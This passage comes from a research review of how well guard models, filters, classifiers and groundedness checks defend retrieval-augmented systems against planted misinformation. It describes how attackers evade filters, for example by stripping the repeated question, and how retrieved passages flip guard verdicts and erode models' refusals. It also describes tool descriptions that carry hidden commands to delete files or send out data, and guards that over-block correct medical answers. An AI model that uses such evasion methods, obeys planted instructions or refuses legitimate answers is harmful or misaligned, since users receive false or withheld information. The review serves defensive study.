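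That comparison is lenient, because reports on different questions should differ more than two reports on the same question. Comparing the poisoned report with several clean reports on its own question would be a stricter test and might reveal the added recommendation. But an operator would first need a report known to be clean. The target here was also an invented restaurant name rather than a false answer to a factual question, and an operator could at least check whether the restaurant exists.

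### Known patterns and agreement between passages

Mohanty and colleagues built a defence, TriShieldRAG, which shows that a filter can catch nearly every planted passage for a reason that has little to do with whether the passage is false. It has three layers. The first screens each document as it enters the collection, the second scores the retrieved passages for trustworthiness, and the third has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. The team tested it with the 500 planted passages that Zou and colleagues released for Natural Questions.

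The first layer initially blocked planted passages for 99 of the 100 questions, and attack success fell from 79% to 1%. This layer looks for repeated words, documents unlike the rest of the collection, and a few patterns typical of attacks. The team's analysis showed that a single attack pattern caused all the blocking. Each planted passage opened with the user's exact question, which gave it a suspicion score of 0.5, and the layer blocks documents that score 0.5 or more.

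When the team removed the question and gave the documents ordinary titles, the first layer caught none of the 500 passages, even though the false claims were unchanged. Removing the question also weakened the attack. Without any defence, its success rate fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, presumably because the retriever returned the passages less often, but only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA. A pattern filter can therefore force an attacker to use a weaker attack, but this benefit is much smaller than the fall to 1% suggests.

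The other two layers did not make up for the loss. The second layer's trust score gives 45% of the weight to the document's source, 35% to how much vocabulary it shares with the other retrieved passages, and 20% to its relevance to the question. The shared-vocabulary part is meant to catch false passages that stand out from the others, so it works only while planted passages are rare. On Natural Questions, planted passages looked more consistent than clean ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set, because they all repeat the same claim. The limit was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The grapefruit case, at 40%, would exceed the limit on two of the three datasets.

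In the experiments, the planted documents carried a label that identified them as poisoned, and the source part of the second layer's score marked them down for it. No operator would have such labels, and Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Even with this help, the full defence failed against the altered passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions with all three layers and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85% with all three layers and 86% with no defence. The vote in the third layer did not help because all three models read the same passages. When every passage was planted, the models agreed almost perfectly and were wrong 99% of the time.

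Mohanty and colleagues describe a planted passage as ordinary, well-formed text whose only defect is that it is false. They add that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures".

### A classifier trained on false passages

A classifier trained on examples might still detect differences that no one thought to write a rule for. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tested this with text much closer to plain misinformation than the product listings. They had a language model rewrite clean passages by adding invented statements, reversing key facts, or inserting misleading reasoning steps. They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to tell the rewritten passages from the originals.

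On Natural Questions, about 85% of the passages the classifier flagged were planted, but it caught only about 22% of all planted passages. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many of the rewrites are too subtle to detect from the text alone without raising many more false alarms. On a collection of medical and scientific documents, the classifier caught 47% to 49% of the planted passages, and about 65% of the passages it flagged were planted.

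The classifier's false positive rates follow from these figures, because each test set had equal numbers of planted and clean passages. The classifier removed about 4% of the clean passages on Natural Questions and about a quarter in the medical collection. Recall was higher than the false positive rate in both cases, so the text contained some information about which passages were planted. But the classifier may have detected traces of rewriting rather than false statements, because a language model had rewritten every planted passage and none of the clean ones.

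A filter with a recall of 0.22 would offer little protection in the grapefruit case. If it had a 22% chance of catching each of the two planted leaflets, independently, both would reach the model about 60% of the time.

The further-trained Prompt Guard and this classifier are both small models trained on examples of the attacks they were later tested on, but F1 was 97% on product listings and about 36% on Natural Questions. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap, since the Natural Questions set contained only 300 planted passages. The more likely reason is that the attacks on product listings add promotional or garbled text that follows a pattern, whereas a rewritten passage may differ from the original in a single fact.

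### The cues that plain misinformation lacks

The table lists the cue that each filter needs and whether the planted grapefruit leaflets would contain it.

| Filter | Cue it needs | Present in the planted leaflets? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | A harmful subject or tone | No, or equally in the clean leaflets |
| Prompt-injection detector | A command or an injection-style marker | No |
| Perplexity filter | Improbable sequences of words | No, and clean leaflets may contain more of them |
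| Duplicate filter | Identical passages | No, if the attacker words each one differently |
| Pattern filter | Features of a known attack, such as the repeated question | Only if the attacker leaves them in |
| Agreement score | Planted passages that stand out from a clean majority | Probably not, with two of the five planted |
| Source blocklist | A page on a listed site | Only if the attacker chose such a site |
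| Trained text classifier | Consistent differences in wording from clean text | Sometimes |

An attacker can avoid most of these cues without changing the false claim. It is much harder to hide that the claim is false and that the passage changes the answer, because the attack depends on both. A filter can use the claim's falsity only if it judges truth.

Kumar and colleagues trained a second classifier that relied largely on how much each retrieved passage influenced the system's answer, which they measured by comparing the answers with and without the passage. It found 79% of the planted passages on Natural Questions, over three times as many as the classifier that used only the text. But some of its inputs depended on the correct answer, which an operator would not know. It also flagged about 42% of the clean passages, because a passage with the right answer can influence the response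 as much as one with the wrong answer.

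## Can a guard on the final answer catch the error?

In the grapefruit case, an output guard may receive only the user's question and the reply "Yes, this medicine is safe with grapefruit", and neither looks harmful. A false date is even harder to detect, because "The treaty dates from 1921" may differ from the correct sentence by a single digit.

The answering model also rewords the planted claim, so any sales pitch or command in the planted passage may well be missing from the answer the guard checks.

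### When a wrong answer triggers the guard

Some guards block a wrong dosage because they block every dosage. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a set of guards for chatbots that talk to patients, gives "You can take 500 mg of X twice daily" as an example of a safety violation. The example doesn't name a medicine, so nobody could tell whether the dose is right. A guard that blocked all such statements would stop a planted overdose, but also the correct dose from a clean leaflet. CareGuardAI also defines harmful medical advice to include incorrect suggestions, but a guard can apply that definition only if it has the right dose or can look it up.

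*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a similar guard for an AI that talks to patients. The guard checks each reply for individualised medical advice and tries up to three times to rewrite any reply that contains it. The developers tuned the guard's prompt on dialogues that medical students had labelled for such advice, so it flags advice whether or not it is correct. This works when a physician will advise the patient later. In an assistant meant to answer questions about medicines, such a guard would remove many correct answers.

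Guards can score very well in medical tests without checking any facts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of three small guards on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 ordinary clinical questions. The guards blocked 97.5–98.6% of the high-risk queries and 3.8–7.4% of the ordinary ones. But they were judging the users' questions, and the high-risk queries were harmful in themselves, unlike the grapefruit question.

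### Harmless documents can change a guard's verdict

Because a guard can judge so little from the answer alone, an operator might also show it the retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a guard's usual task of detecting harmful content. The study covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were given the same kind of prompt to make them act as guards.

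The team collected 6,795 harmful queries and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each. Eight language models then answered the queries using those passages, which produced 54,179 responses. Each guard judged every item twice, once with the passages attached to the query and once without them.

The team counted a flip whenever the two verdicts differed. If g is the guard's verdict, x the query, x_RAG the same query with passages attached, and y the response, then

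input flip: g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)

output flip: g(x, y) ≠ g(x_RAG, y)

flip rate = number of flips / number of items judged

The response y is the same in both output checks, so only the passages can cause a flip. The flip rate measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a flip can also correct a mistake.

On input checks, the guards changed their verdict 10.9% of the time on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. Every query was harmful, so a change from "unsafe" to "safe" was always an error, and 72% of the changes were of this kind. The share of queries that the guards passed rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict 24% of the time, and about 90% of those changes were to "safe".

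Output checks flipped 8.4% of the time on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. GPT-oss-20B was the least consistent, although it was the second most consistent on input checks. The responses came without correct labels, so the team labelled 200 output flips by hand, 150 from harmful queries and 50 from harmless ones. About 64% of these flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. But 46.5% of the flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages made the output guards less reliable without clearly making them more lenient. On harmful queries, the passages made Llama Guard 3 more accurate, since only a third of its 30 labelled flips were errors.

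A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. Increasing the number of passages from one to eight raised GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on output checks only from 12.4% to 15.5%. Random Wikipedia passages caused slightly fewer output flips than relevant ones for four of the five guards, perhaps because relevant text is harder to ignore. Flip rates remained substantial with a different retriever.

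She et al. suggest that harmless context biases guards towards "safe". Their best evidence comes from input checks on 1,569 harmless queries from tests of over-blocking. About two thirds of the changed verdicts also went from "unsafe" to "safe", which corrected false alarms because the queries were harmless. The guards may associate informative prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a longer text makes them less certain. The experiments don't show which.

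The team tried two remedies, and both had small effects. The first let GPT-oss-120B reason longer before its verdict, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on input checks and 1.5 on output checks. The team left out GPT-oss-20B because it often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. The second remedy was a prompt that told the guards to ignore retrieved passages. It reduced flips for all five guards on output checks and for three of the five on input checks. On input checks, however, errors made up a larger share of the remaining flips for four of the five guards.

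The study used harmful requests and genuine Wikipedia text, so its implications for misinformation attacks are inferred. The guards' prompt listed misinformation and unauthorised medical advice as unsafe, but the team did not test false answers to honest questions. If a guard would flag a planted overdose when it appeared alone, adding a few calmly worded leaflets might change the verdict to "safe". The guard would probably wrongly pass the grapefruit answer with or without the leaflets.

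The study's idea of robustness, that a guard's verdict should stay the same whatever passages come with the input, also fits harmful requests better than false answers. A request for help with a bomb is harmful regardless of the Wikipedia passages around it. But the three clean warnings are evidence against the grapefruit answer, so a good guard should change its verdict after reading them. Prompting the guard to ignore the passages would keep it from using that evidence.

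### Retrieval and the answering model's own refusals

Retrieval can make the answering model's own safety training less effective. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five Wikipedia passages. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share stayed very low in both settings.

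Unsafe passages explain only part of the increase. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question, and about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came from sets without one. The model sometimes turned harmless facts into harmful advice, such as using a passage about police GPS trackers to suggest how to escape the police. It also added harmful details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly takes place without retrieved documents, does not carry over well to summarising them.

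In one of their examples, a user asked for a politician's speech that would mislead the public about issues such as climate change. Llama-3-8B refused without retrieval, but when it had five safe passages, some about why people deny climate change, it wrote a speech claiming that the threat is greatly exaggerated. Safety training gave the model a reason to refuse this user, who asked for a falsehood, but it gives no obvious reason to refuse someone who asks about grapefruit and wants the truth.

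Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of the documents' content from the effect of having any documents at all. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave accurate harmful information.

| Model | No documents | A document with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random documents |
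|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave far more harmful information when a document contained it. When the researchers counted unsafe responses rather than accurate ones, Qwen did clearly worse with on-topic documents than with none, and Phi-4 did slightly worse. The other three models gave about as many unsafe responses as they did without documents, or fewer. An and colleagues' finding that safe documents lead to unsafe answers therefore seems to depend on the model. Random documents gave the safest results for all five, so longer input alone does not explain the problem.

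The second column is the most relevant to planted passages. A model that often repeats a document's instructions for making explosives, despite being trained to refuse such requests, is unlikely to leave out a leaflet's claim about grapefruit.

The study also shows that output guards can miss harmful information in informative prose. Three guards labelled the responses, and many that contained the harmful information were not counted as unsafe because fewer than two guards flagged them. Some described historical events or non-violent crimes, and the guards probably should have flagged these. Others said the information was for educational purposes. The guards also differed widely by subject. On questions about fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and WildGuard, a guard from the research institute Ai2, flagged 16.2%. A false answer in the same informative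 tone, on a subject no guard lists as harmful, would be even less likely to be flagged.

### Groundedness checks

A groundedness check, also called a faithfulness check, compares the answer with the retrieved text instead of a list of harms. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* defines a grounded response as one that adheres closely to the given information, without speculation or fabrication. The check is mainly meant to catch claims that the answering model invented. Microsoft also offers a separate detector for hidden instructions.

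*Bidirectional RAG* (2025) gives a typical formula. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. For an answer y with sentences S and a set of retrieved documents X,

grounding(y, X) = (1/|S|) × Σ over s in S of [ max over x in X of P(x entails s) ]

The check finds the passage that best supports each sentence, takes that passage's score, and averages the scores over all sentences. An answer passes if the average is at least 0.65.

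Suppose the inference model gives a probability of 0.95 when a leaflet supports an answer and 0.02 when it does not. The false answer, "Yes, this medicine is safe with grapefruit", scores 0.95 against each of the two planted leaflets and 0.02 against each of the three clean ones. The check uses the maximum score, 0.95, so the false answer passes, as it would with only one planted leaflet. The correct answer also scores 0.95 because the clean leaflets support it, so the check accepts two contradictory answers.

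Averaging over the passages instead of taking the maximum would not solve this. The false answer would score about 0.39 and the correct one about 0.58, so both would fail at the same threshold. A threshold between the two scores would separate them, but only because most of the leaflets are clean. If the attacker had planted three of the five, the scores would swap.

*Bidirectional RAG* describes a system that can add its answers to its document collection if they pass this check and two others, on citations and near-duplicates. A false answer that passed all three could become a source for later questions.

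Some tools look for contradiction instead of support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that scores an answer by how free it is of claims that contradict the context. Answers scored about 0.90 with retrieval and 0.978 without any documents, because without documents there was nothing to contradict. In the grapefruit case, "yes" contradicts the three warnings and "no" contradicts the two reassurances. A strict contradiction check could therefore alert the operator to the conflict but could not identify which side is false.

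Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tried using contradiction, but their inference model gave scores of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text, so they scored only support. In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the support score alone detected none of the roughly 15 poisoned samples (0% recall). With so few samples, the true recall could be as high as about 20%. The test also measured whether the score detected a poisoned document, not whether the answer repeated the document's false claim. Still, one would expect this result from a check that rewards agreement with the documents.

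An answer can follow its sources closely and still be wrong. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with reference articles as sources. One 8-billion-parameter model answered 42.3% correctly without documents and 98.6% with clean ones. When every retrieved article contained a plausible false answer in an authoritative tone, its accuracy fell to 27%. A groundedness check would probably have passed most of the wrong answers taken from those articles.

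Developers of such checks and related methods acknowledge this limit. Microsoft tells users to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) presents a method for making models follow retrieved text more closely and warns that it may amplify incorrect content when someone has manipulated the collection. *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, treats wrong passages as a separate source of error that its faithfulness test does not capture.

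A groundedness check can even reject a correct answer. The judge in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) is instructed to reject any detail missing from the source, even a plausible one, and not to use outside knowledge. Suppose the attacker's leaflets filled all five retrieval slots, but the model had learned about the interaction in training and answered "no". Under those instructions, the judge should reject that answer and accept "yes". Microsoft's optional correction feature, which rewrites ungrounded content to match the sources, could in this case replace the model's correct warning with the attacker's claim.

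## Can a guard model or filter make the attack succeed more often?

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that compared the success rates of a misinformation attack on question answering with and without a content-safety guard. The closest test put Llama Guard filters on agents whose tool descriptions contained malicious instructions. The filters lowered the attack's success on one model and raised it slightly on another, by a margin that could easily be chance. The idea that a guard can help an attacker therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of filters and warnings.

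Whether a guard can raise the attack success rate depends on what happens to the text it flags. An output guard that withholds flagged answers and leaves the rest unchanged cannot raise the rate, because it creates no new wrong answers. But it can make the answers that users receive less reliable. Suppose a system under attack gives 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and the guard withholds 5 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones, because correct warnings sound alarming. The attack success rate falls from 50% to 45%, but 45 of the 75 answers that users receive, or 60%, are wrong.

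A passage filter can raise the attack's success rate because it changes what the model reads. The rate can also rise if a guard adds instructions to the model's prompt, or if the system asks the model for a new answer when the guard flags the first one. For example, the guard might flag a correct answer because it contains a frank warning, and the model might then leave the warning out of its second answer.

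### The arithmetic of unequal removal

Suppose the retriever returns p planted passages and c clean ones. The filter removes each planted passage with probability r (its recall) and each clean passage with probability f (its false positive rate). On average, (1 − r)p planted passages and (1 − f)c clean ones remain, so

odds of planted to clean text after filtering = (p / c) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

If r equals f, as in the equal-score argument, the last fraction is 1 and the mix stays the same. If r is lower than f, the fraction is greater than 1 and the planted share rises.

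The table applies this to the grapefruit case, with two planted leaflets and three clean ones. The first two filters are hypothetical. The last two rows use the rates estimated earlier from tests of real filters on other material.

| Filter | r | f | Planted passages left | Clean passages left | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Guard that reacts to alarming words | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 47.5% |
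| Filter that detects planted text fairly well | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4, at its rates on promotional product listings | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.88 | 2.76 | 40.5% |
| Text classifier by Kumar and colleagues, at its rates on Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 2.88 | 35% |

At Llama Guard's rates, the share of planted text rises by only half a percentage point. A guard would have to remove far more clean text than Llama Guard does to help an attacker much.

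The figures in the table are averages, and results for individual questions would vary a lot. If the guard in the second row makes each decision independently, the clean leaflets keep their majority only 39% of the time, tie with the planted ones 42% of the time, and are outnumbered in the remaining fifth of cases. But the decisions are unlikely to be independent, because the three warnings share much of their vocabulary and a guard that flags one will probably flag the others. If it always removed either all three or none, the model would read only planted text about 30% of the time, compared with less than 3% if the decisions were independent. The average planted share in the table would be the same in both cases.

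The formula also treats all clean passages as equally useful. *FilterRAG*, a filter described in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), removes passages with an unusually high density of words related to the question and its answer. According to the paper, it sometimes removes clean passages that are strongly linked to the question. These passages often contain the correct answer, so even a low false positive rate could remove much of the useful evidence.

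For many published defences, nobody outside the research team can do this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the setting the defence uses. *GuardRAG* (2026), a filter built specifically against poisoning, does report removal rates for clean text. It removed at most 10% of the clean passages and most of the planted ones, so its recall was well above its false positive rate.

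Perplexity filters are the clearest published case of a filter that could help an attack by removing clean passages. But when Mohanty and colleagues combined one with duplicate removal, attack success fell slightly. They tested against PoisonedRAG, which fills most of the retrieved slots with poisoned passages, so there may have been few clean passages to remove.

### How far clean passages protect the answer

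A higher share of planted passages matters only if the clean passages were influencing the answer. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* with 49 health questions, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. The questions came from an evaluation programme in which human assessors had labelled documents as helpful or harmful. The team added misleading documents written by a language model. The most damaging kind, called "Liar", was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

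The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer to the 27 general health questions, asked in neutral wording.

| What the model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 88.9% |
| One helpful document | 98.2% |
| One harmful document written by a person | 37.7% |
| One Liar document | 4.4% |

The team then gave the model a helpful document together with a Liar document. Here, the wording of the question leaned towards the correct answer. The model was correct 39.1% of the time when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second, compared with 1.7% with the Liar document alone. A filter that removed only the helpful document from the pair would therefore eliminate nearly all the correct answers.

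Larger sets of ten passages showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 usually answered every question correctly when given eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. With eight Liar passages and two helpful ones, it was correct about 4% of the time on the general health questions, even when the wording favoured the correct answer.

These results suggest that accuracy falls steeply somewhere between a misleading share of 20% and 50%. The grapefruit case lies in that range, so a rise from 40% to 47.5% could matter. The comparison is rough because the 50% figure comes from two documents and the 20% figure from ten passages. Amirshahi and colleagues also chose the documents for each condition themselves, using the assessors' labels, rather than testing a filter.

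Similar evidence comes from adding clean text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that supplying extra correct documents reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1%. Clean passages seem to protect much less against the CorruptRAG attacks, which the same paper introduced. In Korn's test, one CorruptRAG-AK passage among nine clean ones was usually enough for the attack to succeed.

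### Refilled lists, empty lists and single passages

Some systems replace each removed passage with the next one on the retriever's list, which can cancel the effect of unequal removal. If the attacker planted only two leaflets and every replacement is clean, the guard in the second row of the first table leaves an average of 1.9 planted leaflets among five passages, or 38%, slightly less than without a filter. If the attacker planted many more, some of the replacements will be planted too. When the rest of the list has the same mix as the top five, refilling brings the planted share back to 47.5%.

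The replacements may also be less useful. A guard that rejects warnings about overdose will keep rejecting them further down the list, until the system finds passages that don't mention the danger, such as advice on storing the medicine. These passages count as clean in the formula, but they don't contradict the planted claim.

A filter that removes too much can leave the model with no passages. If r and f are both 0.8, it removes all five about a third of the time. The model must then decline to answer or rely on its training. For established medical facts, relying on training can be much better than reading a false document; GPT-4.1 scored 88.9% without documents. It would help little with questions about a company's internal policy, which the model has probably never seen.

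The risk is greater when the filter leaves few passages. If it removes each leaflet, clean or planted, independently with probability 0.8, there is an 18% chance that it removes all three clean leaflets and leaves at least one planted one. Without the filter, the three clean leaflets would always remain. There is also about a 31% chance that only clean leaflets remain. So a filter that removes passages at random can turn some failed attacks into successes, even though it leaves the average mix unchanged.

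In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how much useful material some filters discard. They asked twelve language models to recommend products in 225 cases, with ten retrieved web pages for each case. In the standard attack, they replaced a real brand with an invented one in the top three pages, and the models recommended the invented brand 42.7% of the time.

Luo and Chen then tried two filters on the finished recommendations. The first kept a brand only if the same model could have suggested it without any web pages. It removed 95% of the fake recommendations but also, on average, 68% of the legitimate ones. The second kept only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages, and it removed 90% of the fake recommendations and 63% of the legitimate ones. The filters reduced the odds that a recommendation was fake by factors of about six and four, respectively.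 An attacker could get past the second filter by altering a fourth page.

For attacks that need only one passage, the planted share matters less than whether any planted passage gets through the filter. The better hypothetical filter in the first table has a recall of 0.60 and reduces the planted share to 23%. But if its errors on the two planted leaflets are independent, at least one leaflet reaches the model 64% of the time.

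By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how much a filter can help a strong attack. Suppose there is one planted passage and the model never gives the attacker's answer without it. If the filter's recall is r, the attack can succeed at most a fraction 1 − r of the time after filtering, even if the filter also removes every clean passage. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 83% of questions in Korn's test, so under these assumptions any filter with a recall above 17% must lower its success rate. A filter is more plausibly going to backfire when its recall is very low and the clean passages had been preventing many of the wrong answers.

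Removing clean text can also move a planted page up the list. When Luo and Chen altered only the top page, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand in 27% of cases. The same page in any lower position succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time. So a filter that removed a clean page from first place could strengthen an attack that rarely worked from second place. The effect of position may be specific to product recommendations, though, because the order of the two documents made little difference in the health study.

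Reordering pages can also help the defender. Luo and Chen moved professionally edited pages to the top and pages with user-generated content to the bottom, without deleting any. On six open-weight models, this lowered the rate of fake recommendations from 50.4% to 42.1%.

### A stricter relevance filter in news forecasting

The most direct evidence that stricter filtering can help an attacker comes from a study of a relevance filter, not a safety filter. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied systems that retrieve news articles and estimate the probability of a future event. They used 500 questions with known outcomes and a collection of 17.4 million articles. For each question, they planted five invented articles that supported the answer "yes".

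The system retrieved 20 articles, and a language model rated the relevance of each from 1 to 6. Lu and Zhang compared two versions of the forecaster, both built on the same small model. The table shows the settings and results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A flip is a forecast that the attack moved from below 50% to above it. The net shift is the average rise in probability minus the rise caused by five neutral articles on the same topic. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

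| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum relevance rating | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum number of articles kept | 10 | 5 |
| Planted articles kept, on average | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Forecasts flipped | 74% (68–79) | 77% (73–82) |
| Net shift | +0.18 (0.16–0.19) | +0.22 (0.20–0.24) |
| Brier score without the attack | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| Brier score under attack | 0.451 | 0.432 |

The planted articles had an average relevance rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Raising the threshold therefore removed genuine articles faster than planted ones, which is the case where r is below f. If both versions kept the maximum number of articles, the planted share rose from 41% to 74%.

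The real increase was probably smaller. In a separate test, Lu and Zhang had the looser version make one forecast for each article it kept and one with no articles, which they describe as about seven forecasts. That implies it kept about six articles rather than ten, so the planted share may have started nearer to 70%.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the filter, because the stricter version had a different prompt, with instructions to consider how often such events usually happen and to discount speculative reports. Its forecasts were lower before the attack, averaging 0.39 instead of 0.49, so there was more room to push them up. The confidence intervals for the flip rates overlap. Those for the net shift do not, but when the planted articles argued for "no", the two versions differed by only about 0.01 and the intervals overlapped.

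Other results support a link between the planted share and the attack's effect. With the looser filter, the average shift was 0.22 before subtracting the effect of neutral articles, and it reached 0.39 when at least three quarters of the kept articles were planted. The shift may instead have been larger because those questions had little genuine coverage, so any article would have had more influence.

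The stricter version was also still slightly more accurate than the looser one under attack (last row of the table). The attack did more damage to it, but it had been more accurate to begin with. An operator who looked only at the flip rate might therefore choose the less accurate system.

Tests of other defences sometimes show small increases in attack success, and most of these could be noise. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) compares several defences on 241 questions from five datasets. On the financial dataset FiQA, attack success rose from 18% to 26% with a paraphrasing defence. On MS-MARCO, it rose from 20.9% to 23.3% with TrustRAG, which filters passages. With roughly 50 questions per dataset, the first increase amounts to about four questions and the second to one. Across all five datasets, paraphrasing made almost no difference on average, and TrustRAG lowered attack success slightly.

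A defence can do some harm even when the total number of successful attacks stays the same or falls. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that defences can introduce the attacker's answer on some questions while preventing it on others.

### Truthful passages on sensitive topics

A content-safety guard seems most likely to remove more clean text than planted text when the subject is sensitive and the truth is more alarming than the planted claim, as in the grapefruit case. This is a hypothesis, because I found no test that measured how much of each kind of text a guard removes on such questions.

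Some indirect evidence supports the first half of this, that guards wrongly flag documents on such subjects. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to look for unsafe documents among the Wikipedia passages retrieved for their harmful questions. They report that it often flagged safe documents, which they attribute to its training mainly on model-generated text. They had to add a second model as a judge and then check the flagged documents by hand. But they don't give a false positive rate, and they planted no false passages, so we can't tell from their work whether the guard would have caught those at a higher or lower rate.

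Filters designed against poisoning can also remove honest documents. The defence by Kumar and colleagues includes a filter that removes passages with a large influence on the answer. They warn that it can flag honest documents that express opinions, especially when a question is ambiguous or the facts are disputed. On such questions, a minority view and a planted falsehood may both change the answer.

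A guard that reacts to alarming words could also make the attack succeed less often. If the truth is reassuring and the planted claim is frightening, such as an invented report that a vaccine has killed hundreds of people, the guard would remove more planted passages than clean ones without checking any facts. Whether such a guard helps or harms may depend on which side of a question sounds more alarming, and an attacker can choose questions where the truth sounds more alarming than the planted claim.

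### Guards, warnings and the model's own caution

Language models have some caution of their own, so a guard might help an attack by interfering with that caution as well as by removing text. A warning could also interfere with it.

The main evidence that a guard model can make an attack succeed more often comes from the tool-poisoning test in *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The test used agents that read descriptions of software tools before deciding how to use them. An attacker adds a harmful instruction to a description and presents it as a normal requirement of the tool. The team built 32 test cases and ran each one five times, for 160 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if they found its effects in the test environment, such as a new file or data sent to a server.

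Liu and colleagues then added filters based on Llama Guard to two of the eight models. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o, but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that the filter's system prompt may have interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse, but they didn't test this explanation.

Chance could account for the increase. If the filtered test also had 160 runs, the difference is about three runs. Three failed attacks in one set of 160 and none in the other would occur about a quarter of the time even if the filter had no effect. The five runs of each case are also unlikely to be independent, which weakens the evidence further. But the baseline success rate was already 98%, so the test could not have revealed a large harmful effect on Gemini.

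The fall for GPT-4o is much harder to attribute to chance. A rate of 84.4% would result if the filter had reliably stopped five of the 32 cases and no others. But these attacks contained instructions to run commands, delete files or send out private data, which give a guard more to detect than a false statement about grapefruit does. The guard still missed most of them.

Luo and Chen found a larger increase when they prompted their twelve models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. Fake recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points overall. They rose by an average of 24 points on the six closed models, including 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while they fell by an average of 3 points on the six open models.

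With 225 products per model, differences of this size are very unlikely to be noise. Luo and Chen think the prompt draws a model's attention to an invented name that it would otherwise have ignored. A related experiment supports this explanation. Turning off the step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer reduced fake recommendations by 18 points on one model and 9 on the other.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The invented brand appeared on three pages, so the instruction to favour claims with several sources may have helped it. The scoring could also have exaggerated the effect, because it counted any answer that contained the fake name, and a sceptical model might mention the name to warn against it. Luo and Chen checked the 1,154 fake recommendations from the main test and found warning language in fewer than 1%. But that test did not use the sceptical prompt, which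 is most likely to produce warnings.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, report a superficially similar result. They gave models long messages about misinformation, each with a warning, an example and a rebuttal, then asked them to rate the credibility of other texts on a seven-point scale. On one of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, the messages raised the ratings of supposedly misleading texts by 0.23 to 0.27 points.

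However, most of those texts were not false. A language model had written them to be misleading, but when the researchers checked a sample of 150, they judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The higher ratings are therefore not evidence that warnings make a model accept false claims.

The same study also included 196 deliberately false notices, such as fake demands for payment or wrong information about a deadline. The user asked the model to carry out the action in the notice, and the model had simulated tools to do so. Some models first received a short warning that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee payments are common in fraud, with an instruction to verify such claims. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful actions and how often it completed matching legitimate requests.

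| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
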